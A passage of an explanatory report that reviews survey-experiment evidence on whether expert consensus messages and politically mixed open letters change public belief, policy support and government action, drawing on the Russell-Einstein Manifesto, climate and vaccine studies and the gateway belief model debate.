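# Do Politically Mixed Expert Statements Change Public Belief or Policy?

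## Expert statements and the argument for mixing their signers

An expert statement is a text that several experts publish over their own names, usually to change public opinion or government policy. Common forms are open letters, petitions and declarations. Physicists used them to warn about nuclear weapons in the 1950s, economists have used them on climate policy, and AI researchers have published several since 2023. Organisers often seek signers from both the political left and right, expecting readers to trust such a list more than one from a single camp. A *mixed list* has signers from opposing camps, and a *one-sided list* has signers who come, or seem to come, from one camp. Research on climate communication, public health, economics and lobbying bears on whether mixed lists persuade anyone who would otherwise stay unpersuaded.

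### What counts as an expert statement

The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* in London on 9 July 1955. Its signers were Russell and ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They also wrote that, as far as they could find, experts' views on the danger did not depend on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

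A *consensus message* reports what share of experts agree on a claim, for example "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change". A signed letter doesn't report a share. Someone who sees 3,000 names learns that 3,000 experts agree, but not how many others read it and declined to sign. Most of the experimental evidence is about percentages, so it applies less directly to signed letters.

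An assessment report is a long review of the evidence by a panel with a formal mandate. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988. Its authors spend years reviewing published research and grade their confidence in each main finding. An open letter is usually about a page long and relies mainly on the reputations of its signers.

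An *endorsement* is support for a claim or policy from a named person or group, without new evidence. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both warned about AI at a Washington conference (AFP, *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment*, 2026). Neither man is an AI expert, so the audience could learn something from their appearance about which political camps take the issue seriously, but very little about AI.

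Real lists do not fit these distinctions neatly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls the signers a "politically diverse coalition". They include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

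The *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* of January 2019 had signers who included 27 Nobel laureates and 15 former chairs of the Council of Economic Advisers, the body that advises the US president. Those chairs had served presidents of both parties, so the list mixed experts with different politics. The superintelligence list also includes political celebrities, and a conservative who warms to it may be responding to Glenn Beck rather than to any scientist. Evidence about one kind of list may therefore not apply to the other.

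### Four things a statement might change

An expert statement might change four things, and it can change one without changing another. The first is what researchers call *perceived consensus*, the share of experts that a member of the public thinks agree. The second is what people themselves believe, such as whether humans are warming the climate. The third is *policy support*, meaning how far a person favours a government measure. This can differ from belief, since someone may accept climate science and still dislike a carbon tax. The fourth is what governments do.

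According to the gateway belief model, a theory from psychology, people underestimate how much scientists agree. Correcting their estimate also changes their own beliefs and worries, though by less, and these changes together predict support for public action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) tests the model on climate change by pooling earlier studies, and concludes that highlighting the consensus raises support for climate action.

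Vaccination research has produced a less encouraging result. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that telling people how far scientists agree about vaccines raised perceived consensus by about 10 percentage points. It found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination, although perceived consensus and support are strongly correlated in surveys. A rise in perceived consensus is therefore weak evidence that a message worked if the organisers wanted a policy adopted.

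### The argument for a mixed list

Organisers rarely write out the reasoning behind a mixed list. Laid out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Hearing that experts agree changes what people believe.
2. Changed belief becomes policy support or action.
3. A mixed list persuades more than a one-sided one.
4. Signing does not cost experts their credibility, and the message survives when rival experts contradict it.
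5. Officials respond.

Only the third premise is directly about mixing. The others would be needed to justify almost any expert statement, though mixing may help with the fourth if it makes a list of signers harder to dismiss as partisan.

The premises do not form a single chain either. Officials also read open letters, and a senator may take a mixed list as a sign that acting is politically safe, whatever the public thinks. In that case, premise 5 could support the argument even if premises 1 and 2 were false. Public opinion can also change without the legislature acting. And each premise can be only partly true, so that a statement has a small effect at every step and an effect on policy too small to notice.

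A serious alternative to premise 3 is that people listen to their own side. If so, an organiser should match the signers to the audience, using conservative signers for conservatives and progressive signers for progressives, on separate letters if necessary.

Both theories had appeared by 1955, as Andrew Bone recounts in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*. Russell at first doubted the value of a scientists' declaration because he was sure it would carry no weight in Russia unless only Communists and their sympathisers signed it. He soon changed his mind, and early in 1955 he told Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Communist and Nobel laureate, that the signers should have "no common political complexion". Einstein agreed that politically committed people like Joliot-Curie could sign, as long as people from the other side balanced them.

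Seeking politically mixed signers required compromises and led some scientists to refuse. Russell added a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, a policy he had publicly argued against, because he felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". The American geneticist Hermann Muller signed only after Russell let him state his reservations in a footnote. Harold Urey, an American chemist, refused and told Russell that he disliked some of the people on the list, especially Communists from democratic countries. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn also refused, on the grounds that the eastern side had used peace resolutions for propaganda. The Soviet, Chinese and Indian scientists Russell approached did not sign, so the list was less broad than he had sought.

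Six days after Russell's press conference, a second declaration appeared, organised by Max Born, who had signed Russell's text, and Otto Hahn, who had refused to. It was close to the manifesto in spirit, but all eighteen initial sponsors were scientists with a strong western orientation. Bone reports that others were deliberately excluded. The Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, who had also signed Russell's text, had advised Born that an appeal would matter most if it came only from western scholars, with no known Communists among them.

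Recruiting signers from the other political camp can soften a statement's wording and drive away signers from one's own camp. Organizers therefore seldom choose between two lists that differ only in their politics, and an experiment that changes the names but not the wording will miss these effects.

### How survey experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on premises 1 to 4 comes from survey experiments, which the research network EGAP defines in *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* as experiments conducted within a survey. Researchers randomly assign respondents to see different messages, then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike apart from the message, so any difference in their answers reflects the message plus some random noise.

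*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tried the method on 7,000 people, of whom 3,488 saw the standard message about scientific agreement and 3,512 formed a control group. The researchers then measured perceived consensus, belief in climate change, worry and support for public action separately. In every country, perceived consensus was higher among those who had seen the message, though the size of the difference varied.

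Such a study leaves out much of what happens to a real statement. Participants usually see the message only once. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, the best version of a climate message brought people's average estimate of scientific agreement to 89%, 8 points below the true 97%. The researchers thought repetition by several trusted sources would probably close more of the gap, but they had not tested this, and they said their studies did not show how long the effect lasts or how well it withstands counter-claims. Survey respondents are also shown the message directly, while most of the public never opens an open letter.

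Survey experiments usually measure opinions minutes after people see a message, and later answers can differ. Alexander Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment in which one way of presenting a bill raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41, but only about half the sample came back, too few to distinguish the later figure statistically from either zero or 0.71. Coppock also lists experiments whose effects lasted well. Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk raised the concern about whether effects last in 2007, in *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined*.

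Another worry is that respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a *demand effect*. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the study was testing. The results did not change. Even paying respondents to answer as the researchers expected made no detectable difference on average, although it did in some individual tests. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the wider literature and judged the likely impact limited.

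Gaurav Sood suggests in *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) that respondents may fail to please the researcher simply because they are not reading closely. Survey experiments would then avoid one source of bias but have another, since inattention would tend to make measured effects too small. This explanation fits less well with *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections. In that study, 73% of participants listed the real aim among its purposes, so they had been paying attention, yet several checks found no sign that a wish to please drove the results.

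Perceived consensus also has a weakness as an outcome measure. A respondent who reads that "97% of scientists agree" can repeat that figure when asked to estimate the share of scientists who agree. Some of the rise in the estimate is therefore memory, which is weak evidence that the person found the claim convincing. This is a reason to give more weight to the other outcomes.

### Reading an effect size

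Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. They write it as d, or as g when they correct for small samples.

*Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* gives numbers to work with. People who read that medical scientists agree about vaccines estimated that agreement at 89.80% on average, and the control group at 83.93%. The difference is 5.87 points. Individual answers had a spread of about 9.8 points, and 5.87 divided by 9.8 gives d = 0.60. (The control group had only 43 people, so the figure is rough.)

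An effect size d can be pictured as a position in the control group. If answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average person who saw the message scores higher than a share Φ(d) of the control group, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no effect, the share is 50%. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022), a pooled analysis of 43 experiments, reports the two effect sizes that matter most for premise 1, which are 0.55 for perceived consensus and 0.12 for people's own belief.

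| Outcome | Effect size | Average treated person stands above | Chance that a random treated person scores higher than a random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 50% of controls | 50% |
| Own belief, 43 experiments | 0.12 | about 55% | about 53% |
| Perceived consensus, 27 countries | 0.47 | about 68% | about 63% |
| Perceived consensus, 43 experiments | 0.55 | about 71% | about 65% |

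Belief moves about a fifth as far as perceived consensus. If exactly half the control group leaned towards accepting a claim, a shift of 0.12 in belief would raise that to roughly 55 people in 100. That could decide a close referendum, but only if everyone saw the message and the effect lasted until polling day. If one voter in ten saw it, the gain would be about half a percentage point.

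## Does hearing that experts agree change what people believe?

Hearing that experts agree changes people's own beliefs a little, and their estimate of how many experts agree much more. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments on climate change, with a smaller group on genetically modified food, which many people distrust although most scientists consider it safe.

### Estimate, reveal, ask again

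In the usual experiment, people guess what share of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. The researchers then show them the true share, normally 97%, and ask for a second guess, while a control group reads something unrelated. Some researchers skip the first guess, but asking for it seems to strengthen the effect. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, answers changed most when people had guessed first, perhaps because someone who has just said 70% notices how far off that was.

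*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that hid its purpose from participants. The researchers advertised a survey about popular news topics and told participants that it would pick one of 20 topics at random, though everyone got climate change. After their first guess, participants read a statement supposedly picked at random from a database of media statements. One group read that "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening". A second group read the same sentence and another saying that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis. The control group read that "97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice per day". Everyone then read a paragraph about the film *Dune 2* and answered a question about it before guessing again.

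The control group's message about dentists also included the number 97. Without it, estimates might rise simply because people had just seen a large number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The film paragraph put some time between the message and the second estimate. Participants rated their own beliefs, worry and support for public action only once, at the end, so for those outcomes the test compares groups and does not measure change in individuals.

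### Why estimates move more than beliefs

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* covers 43 experiments, of which 33 were about climate change, eight about genetically modified food and two about vaccines. The average effect was 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief, each based on more than 30,000 people.

The average effect on belief is smaller than the average effect on perceived consensus, but more dependable. The researchers calculated that the true effect in a new experiment should fall between 0.04 and 0.20 for belief and between −0.22 and 1.32 for perceived consensus. The next experiment might therefore find a large effect on perceived consensus or none. Topic made little difference. Perceived consensus rose by 0.56 for both climate change and genetically modified food. Belief rose by 0.12 for climate change and 0.16 for genetically modified food, a difference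 small enough to be due to chance.

Both averages may still be somewhat too high. Five of the experiments dropped participants who failed a check on the message, which can inflate an effect. Without those five experiments, the average for perceived consensus falls to 0.44. A few research teams preregistered their experiments, filing their analysis plan before collecting data. Those experiments averaged 0.36 for perceived consensus and 0.08 for belief, and the margin of error on the 0.08 just includes zero. There were only seven or eight of them, too few to establish a difference from the rest. But effects are often smaller in preregistered psychology studies, so 0.08 could easily be closer to the truth than 0.12.

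One reason for the gap between the two averages is that the message contains the answer to the question about how many scientists agree. Someone who reads "97%" and believes it can raise their estimate without further reasoning. To change their own view of the climate, they must also think the scientists are probably right and weigh that against everything else they have heard, often over many years. Many people also have strong prior feelings about climate change, but few have them about the exact percentage of scientists who agree.

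Rough arithmetic shows that the two results fit together. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, a message about high agreement raised people's average estimate of agreement among scientists from about 79% to 92%. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, found that people's belief in human-caused climate change, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement among scientists. The 13-point gain should then raise belief by about 3 points. Assuming individual beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect size is 3/25, or 0.12. A reader can thus fully accept the message about agreement and still barely change their own view of climate change.

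Reporting the level of expert agreement can also work against a communicator when that level is low. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people who read a message reporting relatively low agreement lowered their estimates from 79% to 67%, a drop about as large as the rise.

Across the 43 experiments, the researchers counted a message as consensus communication if it reported at least 82% agreement or mentioned a large number of scientists, such as a report by 300 experts. The second kind is close to what a signed open letter offers. The researchers did not compare the two kinds, so the averages can't show whether citing 300 experts persuades people as much as citing a percentage does.

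### The same message in 27 countries

Until recently, most of this research came from the United States. The 27-country test had 10,527 participants on six continents, split almost equally among the control group and the two message groups. Before reading anything, participants estimated agreement among climate scientists at 85% on average, 12 points too low. The average estimate was 76% in China and 89.5% in Germany.

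| Outcome | Effect of "97% agree" (d) | Effect of "97% agree" plus "88% say crisis" (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus that humans are changing the climate | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Belief that climate change is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

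The researchers evaluated these results using Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if a message works with how likely they are if it does nothing. For belief in human causation, the data were about 470 times as likely if the shorter message worked. The ratio was 5 for worry and 0.62 for support for public action, which means the data on support were about 1.6 times as likely if the message did nothing. This is weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support, but it could still have had an indirect effect through belief and worry.

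The extra sentence about a crisis did not increase belief, worry or support. Participants already estimated agreement on that point at 84%, close to the true 88%, so they had little to learn from it. Another reason, the researchers suggest, is that 88% may not be high enough to convince anyone. A reader can take it to mean that one climate scientist in eight disagrees.

The samples were far from representative. The researchers recruited mostly through social media and mailing lists, and 68% of participants had a degree. People with degrees tend to start with fairly accurate estimates, which leaves less room for improvement and may have made the measured effects too small. But people who dropped out right after reading one of the two climate messages had started with lower estimates than those who stayed, so the final sample lost some of the people hardest to convince. A similar share of the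 control group dropped out at that point, which suggests boredom more than hostility to the message.

Van Stekelenburg, Bleize and colleagues, in *Communicating consensus among climate scientists increases estimates of consensus*, also found gains in both estimates of scientific agreement and belief across the globe. Results were weaker in Germany, where Tschötschel, Schuck and colleagues (2021), in *Climate change policy support, intended behaviour change, and their drivers largely unaffected*, found that the message slightly raised people's estimates of agreement but barely changed their attitudes. Most Germans already accept the science, so there is little room for the message to change their views.

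### Are people only repeating the number?

Some of the rise in perceived consensus may only reflect people remembering the figure in the message. *Why the effectiveness of simple messages about the scientific consensus* makes this objection, based on a reanalysis of earlier data and a new experiment with 2,414 people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. It concludes that researchers have probably overestimated how well simple messages work, and recommends measuring more meaningful outcomes instead, such as what people do about the climate.

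The dentist message shows that merely seeing the number 97 isn't enough to raise estimates. But the control group had no reason to connect dentists with climate scientists, while people who read the climate message had been told the answer and may simply have repeated it.

Geiger, Većkalov and colleagues tested the objection in *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* (2026), using the 7,000 people from the 27-country test who saw either the shorter message or the control, and 6,301 Americans from an earlier experiment. They first attributed all second estimates at or near 97% to memory or a wish to please. The message still made estimates more accurate than in the control group, because many people moved towards 97% without reaching it. Compared with people who gave other numbers, those who answered exactly 97% said that the message had persuaded them more, and their own beliefs had shifted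 slightly more. One would expect the opposite if they had only been reciting the figure.

The worst-case calculation is good evidence that memory does not explain the whole effect, but it can't show how much memory does explain. The comparison of people who answered 97% with the others is less convincing, because nobody assigned people to those groups. Careful readers are more likely to remember the figure and to take in its meaning, and that alone would produce the pattern. Several of the researchers were also reanalysing their own data.

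The dispute matters less than it appears to for anyone planning an expert statement, because it concerns the effect of about 0.5 on perceived consensus. The effects on belief, 0.06 to 0.12, are small but largely safe from this objection, because the belief questions ask people to place themselves on a seven-point scale and no figure in the message indicates which point to choose.

People can learn that others agree without changing their own minds. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) reports an experiment in several countries that told people how many of their fellow citizens accept climate change. Most outcomes did not change. A follow-up in Brazil found that people had taken in the figure, since their estimates were 10.8 points higher than those of a control group. The parallel with expert agreement is not exact, because public agreement carries less authority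 than scientific agreement.

### Conservatives and people who distrust scientists

A common worry is that messages about expert agreement provoke what psychologists call *reactance*, a tendency to resist a message because it feels like pressure. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*. They accept that conservatives may feel some reactance, but found no evidence that it makes the messages backfire.

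In the 27-country test, right-leaning participants and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates slightly more than others because they had started lower and so had further to go. Of two people who both began at 75%, the left-leaning one would probably have moved further, which suggests that conservatives give the same claim slightly less weight. The message can still help an organiser narrow the gap between the camps, since conservatives as a group moved slightly more.

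These results also concern people's estimates of expert agreement. The effect on those estimates is large, but people may only be repeating the number they were given. The evidence on belief is more limited. Belief that climate change is happening rose more among people who started with low estimates, but the researchers found weak evidence against the same pattern for belief in human causation, worry and support for public action.

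Other studies have conflicting results for conservatives. Orchinik and colleagues cite an analysis of an international experiment in which the message worked among liberals but not among other groups. In the 43 pooled experiments, the share of conservatives in a sample made no difference to the results. This is a weak test because the American samples were all around 43% conservative, and a sample's average can hide opposite reactions within it.

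Nuclear power is a useful test case because conservatives in the United States side with the scientists on it. About 65% of scientists favour building more nuclear plants, as do most Republicans, while most Democrats do not. In an experiment with 1,634 Americans, some participants guessed the share of scientists who favour expansion, saw that it was 65%, and guessed again. Others did the same for one of the political parties. People who saw the scientists' figure raised their estimates about 9 points more than the others did. More conservative participants raised theirs less, even though the message supported their side, so dislike of the conclusion can't fully explain why conservatives update less. They may trust scientists less whatever the subject, or they may have started closer to 65%.

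The rise in estimates did not make people more favourable to nuclear power. In the statistical model, the change in estimates was associated with lower trust in science and less favourable views of nuclear energy. Little can be concluded from this association, because every participant saw a figure for some group, leaving no control group that saw none, and readers could also infer from the 65% figure that about a third of scientists were not in favour.

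### Skill or collusion?

People who learn that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change learn something about scientists as well as the climate. Orchinik and colleagues studied this with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans, 847 of whom received no information except levels of agreement. These 847 people imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. At each level, they gave their own belief and rated the skill and bias of two groups, scientists who accept the claim and scientists who reject it. Skill meant the chance that an unbiased scientist would find the truth, and bias meant the chance that a scientist would take a position regardless of the evidence.

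For each extra point of imagined agreement, people thought the scientists who accept the claim were 0.15 points more skilled and 0.11 points more biased. Both reactions are reasonable. Experts might all agree because they are good at their work and the evidence is clear, or because they depend on the same funders or dissent would end their careers. One would expect near-unanimity in either case, so a reader who sees it has grounds to take both explanations more seriously.

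A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the field is either honest or captured, meaning that its members follow a party line. An honest field reaches 97% agreement half the time if the claim is true, and one time in a hundred if it is false. A captured field reaches it nine times in ten, true or false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives these results:

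| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the field is captured, before hearing "97%" | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that the field is captured, after | 47% | 84% |
| Chance that the claim is true, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the claim is true, after | 76% | 58% |

Both readers become more confident in the claim and more suspicious of the scientists, and neither is irrational. The message raises the suspicious reader's confidence much less.

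In this example, suspicion can shrink the gain in belief but never turn it into a loss, because a captured field agrees just as often when the claim is false as when it is true. Belief can still fall as agreement rises from one level to another. A field of honest experts usually has a few dissenters, so 99% agreement may look more like a party line than 97% does. In the experiment, 54% of people reported lower belief at 99% than at 97%. Some of that is surely noise, since 42% also reported lower belief at 75% than at 50%, which suspicion of unanimity can hardly explain. Across all levels, about a quarter of people became less convinced as agreement rose.

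Orchinik and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect on belief ran through these judgements of scientists. They put the share at up to about 40%, but it varied widely, from 45% in the main sample and 40% in a second sample of 521 people to only 9% in a third sample of 1,446. The estimates also depend on the assumption that people's ratings of scientists cause their beliefs about the climate. Someone who becomes more favourable to climate science in general may raise both.

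The randomised part of the study provides stronger evidence. Some participants first read a paragraph on the long history of climate science. They rated the skill of scientists who accept human-caused climate change about 2 points higher on the 100-point scale, and their own belief in it was also about 2 points higher. Others read about the institutional rules that limit bias in research. They also rated the scientists as somewhat more skilled, but hardly less biased, and it is unclear whether their belief in human-caused climate change rose at all.

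These results slightly weaken the case for politically mixed lists. Signers from opposing political camps should mainly make a statement look less biased, since people are unlikely to think a conservative physicist knows more physics than a progressive one. But in all three samples, perceived skill accounted for most of the effect that came through judgements of scientists, and the paragraph written to reduce perceived bias barely did so. However, a paragraph about rules is a weaker signal than a well-known opponent's signature, and none of these experiments told people anything about the scientists' politics.

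Explaining why scientific agreement matters can also help correct false beliefs. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) studied more than 1,500 American adults who held false beliefs. They taught participants why scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise it, then gave them a news article reporting a consensus. For genetically modified food, this corrected more false beliefs than the report of consensus alone. It may not work for climate change, where people have had much longer to form opinions of the scientists.

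### How long the effect lasts

In *Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) found that 40% of the effect on perceived consensus remained after 26 days. The effect lasted best among people who were doubtful or dismissive about climate change.

If the effect fades at a constant rate, having 40% left after 26 days means it halves about every 20 days, and only about 4% would remain after three months. Two measurements are not enough to tell whether the rate is constant, and many effects fade quickly at first and slowly later, so the three-month figure may be too low. At 40%, the effect of 0.47 in the 27-country test would fall to about 0.19 after about a month. If the effect on belief faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.12 to about 0.05, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

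Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed an experiment in which everyone saw the 97% figure and returned a week later. Participants who had seen nothing further still estimated agreement at about 90%, while those who had just read about a petition disputing the science estimated it at 83%. The sample was small (207 people) and leaned left. Every participant had seen the message, so the 90% shows only that estimates stayed high for a week, and some participants would have guessed high anyway.

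The usual remedy for fading is to have a variety of trusted sources repeat the message. The 27-country test suggests a limit, because people who already knew the 97% figure changed their beliefs less on reading it again. But its researchers point out that repetition does seem to work for people who hear conflicting claims in between. A letter that gets two days of press coverage and is then forgotten provides neither repetition nor a variety of sources.

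## Does changed belief become policy support or action?

Telling people that climate scientists agree raises their support for public action, but the gain is so small that it is statistically indistinguishable from zero in many experiments. A similar message about doctors and COVID-19 vaccines did more in a Czech experiment, where it changed what people did, and the difference was still there nine months later.

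### The gateway belief model, step by step

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposes a model in which a message about scientific agreement changes people's estimate of how many scientists agree. That estimate affects whether they believe climate change is happening, whether they believe humans cause it, and how much they worry about it, and these in turn affect their support for public action. The researchers call the estimate a gateway because, in the model, the message affects everything else only by changing that estimate.

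The researchers tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100 before and after the message. About nine in ten saw some version of the 97% figure, and the rest read unrelated news. They estimated how much each answer in the model's chain changed for every one-point change in the answer before it. For example, one extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 extra points of belief that climate change is happening. Multiplying these estimates along the chain shows how much of the message's effect reaches the last answer.

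| Answer | Calculation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | effect of the message | 12.80 |
| Climate change is happening | 12.80 × 0.12 | 1.54 |
| Humans cause it | 12.80 × 0.15 | 1.92 |
| Worry | 12.80 × 0.07 + 1.54 × 0.07 + 1.92 × 0.13 | 1.25 |
| Support for public action | 1.54 × 0.08 + 1.92 × 0.08 + 1.25 × 0.19 | 0.51 |

A rise of nearly 13 points in people's estimates of expert agreement translates into a rise of half a point in policy support. A stronger message would not help much. The sample's average estimate began at 67%, so moving everyone to the true 97% would raise it by 30 points, and by the same multipliers support would rise by about 1.2 points.

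### Why correlated links may not be causes

Only the first row of the table comes from a randomised comparison. The other multipliers show which changes tended to occur in the same people. Because people weren't randomly assigned to believe more or worry more, something else could have produced those changes.

If some people move every slider a little further to the right the second time they take a survey, their belief, worry and support will all rise together. The multipliers between those answers will then be positive even if none of them affects the others. Causation could also run backwards, since a person who comes to support climate action may adjust their beliefs to fit. To test the later links properly, a researcher would have to change belief alone and see whether support followed.

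*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports a Polish survey in which 699 people estimated how many medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with belief that the vaccines worked and 0.65 with support for measures such as vaccine certificates. Under a gateway model, correcting the estimates should greatly increase belief and support. Two later Polish experiments did raise the estimates, but they did not consistently change belief, worry or policy support.

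Researchers have also surveyed the same people twice to see whether perceived consensus at one date predicts belief at a later one, with conflicting results. Skeptical Science, a website on climate science and its critics, lists a New Zealand study by Kerr and Wilson that found it did not, and a reply by van der Linden and colleagues that found it did. John Cook, who compiled the list and studies such messages himself, counts 32 of 37 studies as supporting either the model or the messages. Eleven of the 32 are surveys without an experiment, so they are weak evidence that a message would change anyone's support.

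### Kahan's reanalysis and the reply

In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalyzed the data from the 2015 experiment. The published before-and-after averages for belief, worry and support had combined people who saw the message with people who read unrelated news. Kahan separated the two groups and found that support for action rose 2.1 points more among those who saw the message, and belief that climate change is happening rose 2.5 points more. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Worry and belief in human causation did rise by more than chance would explain, but the message accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either.

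Kahan concluded that the experiment gave no evidence of an effect on support. The estimated gain was 2.1 points, and the margin of error puts it between roughly −0.5 and 4.7. But that range includes the half point that the model implies and effects several times larger, as well as zero. The control group had only 115 people, too few to detect an effect as small as the model predicts.

Kahan also compared political parties, since van der Linden and colleagues had reported that Republicans responded particularly well. The message raised Republicans' estimates of scientific agreement by about 28 points, compared with 6 for Democrats, but Kahan found no reliable difference between the parties in its effect on support for action.

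Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, who developed the model, replied the same year in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* They argued that a message can have an indirect effect on support even when the overall effect is too small to detect. They put that indirect effect at 0.50 points, matching the calculation above. They also reported that they had first let the message influence every variable directly, and that these direct influences disappeared once the model accounted for perceived agreement. One would expect this if perceived agreement carries the whole effect, but also if the message barely affected the later answers.

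Their better answer was a new experiment with 6,301 Americans, split evenly between message and control.

| Outcome | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 |
| Worry | 0.11 |
| Support for action | 0.09 |

The comparison of randomly assigned groups shows that the message raises support, and it needs no assumptions about how the message does so. The gain was 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. Kahan objected that a very large sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. That is a fair warning about the word "significant" but a weak objection to running the experiment, since measuring a small effect requires a large sample. The two sides disagree much less about the size of the effect than their papers' titles suggest.

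The question about support may matter more. Participants in the 2015 experiment said whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change. The question mentioned no tax, law or cost, and the most common answer in both groups was the maximum, 100. Someone can give that answer and still vote against every climate bill. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) that measured support for actual policies. Their message initially raised belief in human causation but not support for the policies, and the gain in belief had disappeared six months later.

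*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, published in *Current Opinion in Behavioral Sciences* in 2025, is the broadest test of the whole chain. It pools nine studies with 12,975 participants. The model fitted the data well, and the messages had statistically significant effects on both beliefs, on worry and on support for public action. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* page lists van der Linden as one of the paper's four authors. If the American experiment with 6,301 people is among the nine studies, it supplies about half the participants. A good fit can't show that the later variables affect one another in the direction the model assumes.

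The best evidence that a message raises support is the randomised comparison in the large American experiment. Its estimate of 0.09 is probably near the upper end of the plausible range. The 27-country test, with a similar number of people, found 0.02.

### Do the messages annoy people into opposition?

Reactance, or resistance to feeling pushed, could cancel these small gains. Rode and colleagues review the debate. Ma and colleagues (2019) found that climate sceptics, especially Republicans and Independents, felt more reactance after reading a consensus message, and that this was associated with lower support for climate policy. The gateway model's developers replied that the messages cause no reactance, although conservatives in their own data found them more manipulative than liberals did. Chinn and Hart (2021) then used both teams' designs and found more reactance among people who saw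 a message than among those who saw none, mostly because of Republicans. They warned that such messages might harden opposition to climate action. The model's developers answered that the difference between the parties was small.

Ma and colleagues' argument has the same weakness as the gateway model. They traced a path from the message to annoyance to lower support, but the link between annoyance and support is a correlation, and people who already dislike climate policy are the most likely to find the message annoying. None of these studies reported whether the message lowered support overall.

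Rode and colleagues looked for that overall effect in 20 American experiments. Consensus messages moved climate attitudes by 0.11 among liberals, 0.08 among moderates and 0.06 among conservatives. The margin of error for conservatives just includes zero, and the gap between conservatives and liberals could be due to chance. Other kinds of climate message had an average effect of 0.08 on both liberals and conservatives, so consensus messages don't seem unusually ineffective with conservatives. About a fifth of these measurements concerned policy, and the rest mostly concerned belief, worry and perceived risk.

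The second Polish experiment measured people's attitudes to vaccines and their reactance to the message, meaning whether it annoyed them, made them feel that others were imposing their opinions, or made them think of counter-arguments. Reactance was about 0.45 standard deviations higher for the vaccine message than for a message about brushing teeth, which few people would resent. It was highest among people on the right and people who distrusted scientists, yet the message did not make their attitudes to vaccines worse. In the earlier experiment, the researchers tried to soften the message by first acknowledging that public opinion was divided, but this made no difference.

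### The Czech doctors experiment

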